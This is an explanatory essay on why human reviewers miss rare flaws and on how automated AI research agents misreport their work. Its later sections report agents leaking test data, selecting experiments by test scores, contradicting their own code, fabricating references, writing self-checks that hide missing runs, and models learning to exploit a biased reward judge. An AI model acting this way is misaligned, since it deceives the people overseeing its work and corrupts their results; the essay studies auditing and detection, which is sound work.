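The hit rate is the searcher's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is their false positive rate. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The distance between the two curves is d′, and a higher value means better discrimination. The threshold's position is c, and a higher value means more reluctance to say "present".

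A small experiment shows how the two can diverge. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and food. The table gives the average results for ten of them, with d′ and c calculated from those averages.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
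| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled, but participants' ability to tell tools from other objects, measured by d′, did not change. They became more reluctant to report a tool.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, the threshold was higher by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), with no reliable change in d′. The true shift in the threshold is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported the most extreme shifts, as one would expect if journals favoured striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

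The mammogram results fit this account less neatly. False alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be chance. The average error rates imply a higher threshold in the clinic, with c rising from −0.3 to 0.2, but also a lower d′, 1.4 instead of 1.8. If only the threshold had changed, the drop in false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses to about 17%, well below the observed 30%. The remaining increase may be due to chance, since only one radiologist in the clinic read each inserted case. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly there.

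The leading explanation, which Caruso and colleagues call the dual threshold model, also holds that people stop searching too soon. One threshold is the evidence a person needs before calling something a target. The other is how long they search before giving up, which drops when searches rarely find a target. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students looking for a T or an O among 24 letters, with each target in a tenth of the displays. The students missed 32% of the targets under ordinary conditions. In 17.8% of displays with a target, they never looked directly at it, which accounts for more than half of the misses. Psychologists still dispute how much early stopping matters, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it as the explanation for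 moving displays.

A higher threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a person should say "present" only when the evidence is more likely under "present" than under "absent" by at least this factor:

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of pictures with a target. If both errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. When p is 1%, a radiologist with a d′ of 1.8 who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would set the threshold so high that they missed about 95% of cancers. The radiologists in the study raised their thresholds only slightly. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two parts of the formula cancel when p is 1%, and the threshold should stay where it was when p was 50%. Growing more lenient as flaws become rare is therefore sensible when a missed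 flaw does little harm, as with a tweak to a hobby model, but not when it could corrupt a bank's records.

### Are the misses only slips of the hand?

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of the misses came from answering too soon rather than failing to see the target. After many displays without a target, people get used to pressing the "absent" key and may press it just before they notice one. To test this, the researchers gave ten other people a key for reversing their previous answer.

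Before corrections, the group with the correction key missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools as the tools became rarer, much like the group without the key. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were small enough to be chance. People used the key almost entirely to fix misses. Those without the key also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong. A constant d′ can't show whether people missed tools because they habitually pressed "absent" or because they demanded stronger evidence, since the formulas treat both in the same way.

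Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe published the main reply in 2009, and its title is its conclusion: "Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed". Wolfe's group had also tried penalising people who answered too fast, and misses stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff answered that people might have waited before starting to search. The later eye-tracking results are harder to explain as slips, because people cannot have recognised a letter they never looked at, except perhaps in their peripheral vision.

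The dispute over hurried key presses matters less for slow, careful reading. Answers in the tool search took under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hurried key presses explained missed tumours. Someone who spends an afternoon checking a proof is even less likely to approve it by pressing the wrong key. A person clicking through hundreds of short code changes could well make that mistake, and an undo button would be a simple remedy.

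### When people see more of a rare thing

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began calling more of the ambiguous dots blue, so false alarms rose. Levari's team found that people's categories widened in the same way when they judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

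Feedback seems to determine which kind of error increases when targets become rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had 106 people search for a T among Ls and told them after each answer whether they were right. They were more likely to miss a T when 20% of displays had one than when 80% did. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. When Ts were rarer, their misses did not reliably change, but they reported more Ts that weren't there. One explanation is that people who get feedback are repeatedly told they were right to say "absent", so they learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, people who keep saying "absent" may start to wonder whether they are missing targets.

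Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested medical professionals and novices on pictures of white blood cells, including abnormal ones often seen in leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rarer, though the effect was smaller for the professionals. Without feedback, neither group changed much. People who already know that targets are rare, as radiologists do, can also show the prevalence effect without feedback.

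Reviewers of flagged outputs who know that the evaluator is usually right, and who hear nothing after most approvals, will probably miss more errors, because the silence may act like repeated feedback that they were correct. If they are judging something vague, such as whether code is elegant or an argument is convincing, they may instead start objecting to outputs they would once have passed.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a threshold can outlast the conditions that produced it. Twelve of the novices did the task with feedback first, ending on a stretch in which only a fifth of the cells were abnormal. They then moved to a stretch without feedback in which half were abnormal. Their threshold stayed high for all 120 pictures in that stretch, with no significant change from beginning to end. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people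 also became more conservative after a spell of rare targets with feedback. By analogy, a reviewer who has approved good outputs for months may remain lenient for some time after an agent discovers an exploit and half of its submissions are worthless.

### Fatigue, trust in the machine, and the word "promising"

Long sessions cause misses for a different reason. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and signalled when it made an occasional double jump. They caught fewer jumps after the first half hour. This vigilance decline happens over time at a constant base rate, whereas the prevalence effect is a difference in performance between base rates. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments soon vanish, while an expert can look at a scan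 for as long as they like. Someone reading code can also look for as long as they like, and can take a break.

Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that it occurs mostly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The prevalence effect can occur without automation, as it did among the volunteers looking for tools, who had no assistant to trust. Both can affect a person reviewing outputs that a good evaluator has approved, because flaws are rare and the evaluator is usually right.

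Marking an output as "promising" in effect tells the reader that flaws are unlikely. Lyu and colleagues describe two studies that come close to testing such a label, because they changed what people expected to see. In one, telling people at the start of each block how common abnormal cells would be was enough to produce the prevalence effect in novices and experts. In the other, three groups of radiologists read the same chest X-rays after hearing different things about how common disease was. What they heard affected how often they correctly cleared healthy patients, but it did not significantly change how many sick patients they caught. A "promising" label could plausibly change a reader's verdicts, but the second study gives some reason to doubt that it would always cause more misses. Both studies also gave people base rates, which are not quite the same as an automated judge's praise.

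### What this means for a person reading flagged outputs

Suppose an evaluator marks 1,000 outputs as successful and 20 of them are flawed. A reader who misses 30% of flaws lets 6 through, while one who misses 7% lets through 1 or 2. Even the worse reader reduces the share of flawed outputs from 2% to about 0.6%.

The total number of missed flaws still falls as the evaluator improves, but proportionally less than the number of flawed outputs it marks successful. Using the 2005 figures, if half of 1,000 outputs marked successful are flawed, a reader misses 7% of 500, or 35. If a much better evaluator cuts the flawed share to 1%, the reader misses 30% of 10, or 3. The flawed share is 50 times smaller, but the number of flaws that get past both checks is only about 12 times smaller. The 7% miss rate, measured when flaws were common, would have predicted fewer than one missed flaw.

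When nearly all flagged outputs are flawed, sound ones are the rare target, and the risk is that reviewers reject them too hastily. Mathematicians can face a similar situation, as in the run on Erdős's problems, where most of the flagged proofs failed. In the earlier example with 20 sound outputs in a pool of 10,000, the evaluator passed 14 of them along with 499 unsound ones. A reader who wrongly rejected 30% of those 14 would lose about 4. These mistakes would probably go unnoticed, because people have little reason to recheck outputs that a person has already rejected.

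These calculations use miss rates from experiments in which people searched images. The experiments are good evidence that rarity alone can change people's decisions, and the studies of radiologists and blood-cell specialists show that training doesn't remove the effect. But we can't use them to work out what share of bugs a programmer will miss. Most laboratory volunteers were looking for one or two things they could recognise instantly, and they answered within seconds. A programmer doesn't know in advance what the flaw will look like and may need to follow an argument across several files. Programmers can also run the code, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on how alert they are. Their miss rate could be lower than 30% because they have more time and better tools, or much higher because the flaws are harder to recognise. The most direct way to find out is to give programmers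 outputs with known flaws and count how many they catch.

### Planting known flaws

Airports in many countries use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately when they spot it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, but the system's performance data are classified.

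One use of planted cases is to measure how often a reader misses flaws. A reader who misses 6 of 20 planted flaws has an estimated miss rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. With 30 misses out of 100, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%. Evans and colleagues suggested making their inserted mammograms a routine audit for the same reason. A software team would also have to keep any planted flaws that reviewers approved out of the real product.

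The second purpose of planting known targets is to make flaws seem less rare. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 displays with known targets into 150 ordinary ones. The share of targets people found in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no detectable rise in false alarms. The benefit did not depend on whether people were told how they had done on the planted displays, although those who were told did better overall.

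Planting targets did not, however, help people find kinds that were never planted. In an experiment where people searched for both Ts and Os, planting only Ts helped them find Ts but not Os. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at letters resembling the target Becker's team had planted most often. A review team that planted only random-seed changes, the trick from Karpathy's loop, might get better at spotting those but miss as many timing exploits as before. It also would not learn how often it missed the timing exploits.

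Planting fakes at that rate would add a lot of reading, about 333 fakes for 1,000 flagged outputs. If the gain were the same as in the experiments, the reader would catch one or two more of the 20 real flaws.

### Second readers, practice bursts and other remedies

A complete second reading would take 1,000 more readings. If the second reader also missed 30% of flaws, independently of the first, the number of missed flaws would fall from 6 to about 2. Each extra flaw caught would take roughly 240 extra readings, similar to the 220 to 290 for planted cases. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not catch a larger share of cancers than double screening did.

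A second reader may miss the same errors as the first. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but miss more of the hard ones consistently. This suggests that a second reader is most useful for catching obvious flaws the first overlooked, and less useful for subtle ones that would fool both. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. The mammogram study is somewhat encouraging, since all six laboratory readers found almost half of the cancers missed in the clinic, though they were reading under easier conditions.

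Short bursts of practice have worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower answers and pairs of searchers. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of displays in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, though this also increased false alarms. Becker's team later repeated the idea with 50 practice displays in the middle of 250 ordinary ones, and people found more targets without raising more false alarms. A reviewer could do the same with old outputs, half of them flawed, before starting on the day's outputs marked as successful.

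Feedback on ordinary cases tends to worsen the prevalence effect by repeatedly confirming that nothing is wrong. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on fake identity documents, advises against using such feedback as a remedy. It adds that if anyone knew the right answer to every case, there would be no need for a human screener.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned larger rewards than when all targets earned the same, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect, though the overall improvement may still be worthwhile.

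One change of instructions did remove the prevalence effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it. But they had to pick something from every display, including those without a target. When another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned. A reviewer could adapt the first method by picking the weakest step in every proof or the riskiest line in every code change, then testing it without relying on their own impression, for example with a formal proof checker or a new test.

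## Controlled tests of automated research systems

Some AI systems now choose an experiment, write the code, run it and write a paper about the result. A person who reads only the paper sees very little of what the system did. Researchers have therefore tested these systems on tasks with known answers, or compared the papers with records of what the systems did, to count the faults a reader would miss.

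### A puzzle with a known ceiling

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: picking easy benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and running several experiments and reporting only the one with the best test result.

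The test uses a newly invented puzzle so that the systems could not have seen the answers before. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted only if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The system has to build a model that learns the rule from examples.

To catch leaks, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels.

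Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory looked at the test labels in its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the ceiling in five runs, including three of 100%. It had tested its models on part of the supplied data or on data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not mention this in either paper. Some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left it out.

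A run that scored 100% would top any list of successes. Luo and colleagues knew that this score was impossible because they had set the maximum achievable score themselves. Someone reading an ordinary paper has no known maximum to compare the score with, and would have to read the code to learn that the data had changed.

The systems' other choices looked more haphazard than biased towards good results. When asked to choose four datasets out of 20, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, even though the order changed every time. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets when the list showed the best previous score on each one. The easiest of five difficulty levels then made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the list had no scores. In another test, the instructions gave two accuracy measures to report. The AI Scientist v2 replaced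 both with other measures in 16 of 40 runs, while Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure came first in the instructions.

### Which experiment gets into the paper

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data and compare versions of it on the validation data. They should use the test data only once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version handles new data. If they choose the version by its test score, that score will tend to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

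Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems made this mistake. They took five experiments from the same project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and had each system's own selection step pick one. Then they reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choice as before. They ran this test ten times on each of 20 projects.

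| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

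Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. It never chose the worst-trained candidate before the inversion, but chose it 49% of the time afterward.

The experiment doesn't show how much real papers exaggerate. A careful researcher might also hesitate to report the inverted results, because a model that does well on training and validation data but fails the test looks broken. The exaggeration is smaller when the test has more items. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. With 10,000 test items, as in this experiment, the best of the five would score about half a percentage point too high on average. With 100 items, it would score about five points too high. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many experiments the system tried, which may not be in the paper.

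### Reading the paper or reading the trace

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand, altering the code and the trace to match. An AI classifier judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, trace and code.

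| | Paper only | Paper, trace and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the classifier did about as well as chance. Adding the trace and code helped most with leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 46% to 80%. It helped less with selective reporting, where the classifier missed a third of cases even with the full record.

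Half of the audited projects were faulty, which makes the classifier look more useful than it might be in practice. If only 50 of 1,000 projects were faulty, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 39 of them and wrongly flag 285 of the 950 sound ones. Its precision would be 12%, compared with 72% in the balanced set. Someone would have to check 324 projects to find the 39, which is still much better than checking all 1,000, and only 11 faulty projects would remain among the 676 it cleared. Given only the papers, the classifier would have a precision of 5%, no better than picking projects at random.

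The models were already old when Luo and colleagues tested them. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to write The AI Scientist v2's code, because the system's default model was no longer available, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. A current auditor would probably do better than 74%. It might also do better when given only the papers, since some faults produce implausible numbers. But if a paper leaves out four failed experiments and nothing else looks wrong, even an excellent reader can't detect the omission.

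AI reviewers can agree well with human reviewers and still miss faults that don't show in a paper's text. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that reads only a paper's PDF. It predicted acceptance decisions at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected ones.) The automated reviewer can therefore imitate the conference's decisions, but those decisions also rest mainly on the paper's text.

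*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 117 computer science papers that three coding agents wrote. An AI system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored each paper from its manuscript alone. Other AI reviewers then scored the papers with access to the code and logs, and the researchers themselves compared every paper with its files.

| Agent and model | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers that contradict their own files | Papers with fabricated references |
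|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as human submissions to ICLR, which averaged 5.42. When reviewers could see the files, its lead over Codex shrank from about half a point to a tenth. The fall in scores is weaker evidence than Luo's comparison because Zhang and colleagues changed both the reviewers and what the reviewers could see. The change of reviewers does not affect the mismatches Zhang and colleagues found by hand.

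The same figures give some support to reading the high-scoring manuscripts first. Only 12 of the 117 manuscripts scored 6 or more, roughly the level for acceptance at ICLR. Eight came from Claude Code, four from Codex and none from Kimi Code, the agent that invented the most. If the mismatches were spread evenly among each agent's papers, about 22% of the 12 would contradict their own files, compared with 38% of all 117. However, someone who read only the manuscripts would not know which of the 12 were wrong.

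The manuscript-only reviewer was also a weak judge of human work. Zhang and colleagues concluded from its reviews of 200 ICLR submissions that it favoured accepting 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a paper with a favourable review would have only a 41% chance of having been accepted.

Some developers already have people check the files. *FARS* (2026) reports on a system that generated 166 papers. Under its review standard, reviewers are supposed to compare each manuscript with the code, logs and raw data, and to look for eight kinds of fault, such as citing a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

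### How common the faults are in newer systems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on harder work. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, each proposed at least one unpublished follow-up to a paper of their own and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents were given these conditions in advance and attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit and up to five further sessions to improve their work.

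An AI judge compared each of the 135 papers with its code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work the agent had not done. Only two papers contained outright invented results, with numbers typed into the code and presented as if the agent had computed them. None of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions.

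A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so the 114 failures include some papers with only minor faults. Under a looser rule, which passed any paper that met at least 90% of the criteria, 104 still failed. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which also competed and came first among the nine contestants, so it may have favoured its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up on misattributed numbers in the same papers, explains that the judge had to justify each verdict in writing and point to evidence. Lee and colleagues ran the judge four times on every paper and took the majority verdict.

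The results varied greatly between models. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 5, passed on none. The overall failure rate of 114 out of 135 papers will therefore go out of date quickly, and it is a poor guide to how often the best current system misreports its work. The value of an audit also depends heavily on the base rate. If 84% of papers were faulty, as here, an auditor with the error rates of Luo's classifier would have a precision of 93% instead of 12%.

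Lee and colleagues also read the traces of 64 submissions to see how the agents checked their own work. In 58 of them, the agent had either taken a limited check as proof of more work than it had done or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out one of the settings for all four families. It then wrote another program to check that every experiment had run, but copied the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. The checker counted 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

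A reviewer learns very little from a passed check of this kind, because the check contains the same mistake as the work. To find the missing experiments, the reviewer would have to look beyond the final result and compare the plan with the list of runs.

### Ideas that agents dropped too early

The tests so far mostly concern flaws in finished papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some evidence on ideas that agents discarded. They gave the research question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for using the model. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

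Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But they thought the agents had started well, with hypotheses similar to their own first ideas. The agents then dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours and never tried the others. The other tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal signals, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would help, which the author who reviewed that paper called "a huge leap".

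The agent itself rejected the abandoned ideas on weak evidence, which shows how a sound output could go unflagged without any external evaluator. These are not proven cases, because nobody knows whether the ideas would have worked. A person who saw only the final paper would see a dull negative result and might conclude that the research question was a poor one.

The agents also sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds, their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but the more lenient Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Someone who opened these papers because one reviewer had approved them would have been relying on the most lenient one.

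The agents in the shadow evaluations did much better on honesty than those in the other tests. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw exchanges with the model, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce their results. The sample was small, at two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But a third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different set-up, had nearly all the same weaknesses.

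Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because conference acceptance is weak evidence that a system does good research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The public would then be judging the system only by its successes without knowing it.

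### People who decide before the result is known

Reviewers can also look at the work before there is any score. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tried this with a system for social science that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person approved the research question and then the method before seeing any final estimates, and later decided whether to publish. Fixed code handled the data and the statistics, and the AI did the rest. In the comparison version, the AI wrote its own code and nobody intervened.

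Three experts judged 100 runs of each version without knowing which version they were judging. They found a critical failure in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. The gap was widest on a dataset of Chinese household registers from the Qing dynasty, where the rates were 88% and 16%. Very few published studies mention that dataset, so the AI had probably seen little about it in training.

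Zhu and colleagues did not count a run as a failure if the person refused to publish it, so the 16% reflects only the failures that got past the people and does not measure how good the AI's work was. The experts found that 35% of the supervised runs lacked a credible way of separating cause from coincidence, so at least 19 of the 100 runs had that weakness without counting as failures. If the people had refused to publish 20 of the 100 studies, for instance, the failure rate among the published ones would be 20%, still far below 72%.

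A smaller experiment separated the two changes, with 20 runs in each condition.

| | People make decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI writes its own code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The drop from 70% to 20% is too large to plausibly be chance. The separate effect of the human decisions is less certain. With fixed code, failures fell from 7 runs to 4 under human decisions, but that difference could easily be chance, and the counting rule favours the human decisions.

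In one case, an automated research system proposed to measure whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation in the body, by comparing city residents with rural people who had enrolled. The comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard statistical check showed clearly that they were not. The AI played this down in its early drafts, and the person involved eventually refused to publish. Someone who had read only a polished draft would have found the problem much harder to notice.

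### Training on the outputs that score well

Evaluators also provide the scores used to train AI models. If developers train a model on outputs that an evaluator passed, any exploits among them become examples for the model to copy, and a mistake that affected a few of those outputs can spread to most of what the model produces after training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced reward hacking under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI judge scores a model's answers against a list of criteria, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. The researchers deliberately biased the judge by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They also recorded the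 score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores began to diverge.

In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The score used in training kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478 of training, depending on the set-up. Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the irrelevant feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training. Someone reviewing high-scoring answers would then find the exploitation hard to notice, because the first examples would look like good answers that happened to include a harmless feature.

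Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to work out from the training records when the exploitation had started, without showing it the hidden bonus. It did well when it compared answers from many stages of training. In one unsuccessful trial with an earlier model, it looked mainly at the first and last stages and put the start at step 631 instead of about step 116. The researchers conclude that an auditor "should not only inspect the latest high-scoring outputs" but also pick out a suspicious habit, measure how common it was at several points in training, and read closely around the point where it began to spread. Monitors that separately judged samples from 16 fixed points missed the exploitation in three of the six cases, and showing them the scores did not help.

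This is direct evidence against reading only the current successes, but it comes from an artificial setting. The model was small, with about 4 billion parameters, and the researchers chose faults that leave visible signs in the text. Subtler exploits could be harder to find by any method.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses material that wasn't used to produce or choose an output. Like a retest, it usually lowers a score that came from luck. It can also lower a score that came from an exploit, unless it has the same fault as the original evaluator. Held-out tests are an attractive remedy for false successes because they take much less human time than reading traces.

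Held-out test data provides an independent check only if the automated system cannot use it during development. The AI Scientist v2 had test data set aside in the usual way, but its selection step had access to the scores, so they were no longer independent. In Lee's experiment, the judge found that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of the 135 projects, although their instructions included the rules on its use. Keeping the test data, or at least the scores, inaccessible to the system is safer than telling the system not to use them.

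The test must also measure something different from what the evaluator rewards. Wang and colleagues gave their models several tests after training, and two of the tests, IFBench and Arena-Hard, gave conflicting results. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions. On Arena-Hard, another AI judge compares pairs of answers.

| Bonus during training | IFBench score | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
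| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| For certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| For a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| For self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

IFBench scores showed the damage in every case. On Arena-Hard, however, the model that had learned to praise itself scored higher than the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second judge happened to give higher scores to some of the same habits. A team that relied on Arena-Hard alone would have chosen the self-praising model, even though it was the worst of the four at following instructions.

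Held-out tests suit tasks with a clear measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including using a weaker AI model to train a stronger one. Agents' bad record in writing papers therefore doesn't mean that their results are unreliable everywhere. But held-out tests can only score finished work. Kirgis and colleagues could not have used one to judge the ideas their agents abandoned, because the agents never developed those ideas far enough to test.

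## Records from automated mathematics and laboratory science

In real research, unlike in controlled tests, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the best evidence is a record of how many outputs a system produced, how many its evaluator passed, and what people found when they read the ones that passed. Few projects publish all of this, and the most complete example comes from mathematics.

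### A week on 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved conjectures, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them and marks which are still open. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Aletheia's evaluator, which reads a proposed solution in ordinary mathematical prose and judges whether it could be right, passed 212 of the 700 answers.

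Mathematicians then read those 212. Most were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they aimed to narrow the set quickly and accepted that some of their judgments would be rough. They left 27 candidates for a few specialists, who checked each one closely and asked outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

| Stage | Answers | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
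| Passed by the evaluator | 212 | |
| Graded (the other 12 were ambiguous) | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The other 137 graded answers were fundamentally flawed. The evaluator's precision was therefore 31.5% for answers without a fundamental flaw, 6.5% for answers that settled the intended question, and 2% for new answers. People had to read about 15 answers to find one that settled the intended question, and 50 to find a new one.

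### What slipped past the evaluator

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved the wrong problem. Most often, Aletheia had misread a technical term. "Completeness", for example, has a strong and a weak sense, and nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses. The unintended reading often made the problem trivial. In other cases the website had miscopied the problem, or Erdős had left something out. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as the site stated it. The site had copied Erdős's paper accurately, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's wording was flawed. An evaluator that only compares a proof with the given statement will pass all of these answers.

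Nine of the 13 remaining problems already had published solutions. For five of them, Aletheia had found the published solution. For the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found an earlier one. The answer to problem 1089 appeared in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues searched the traces and found no sign that Aletheia had copied these four solutions, but it could still have learned them in training.

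The team spent longer looking for earlier solutions and working out what each problem meant than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts found older work. No solution was dropped because of a mathematical error.

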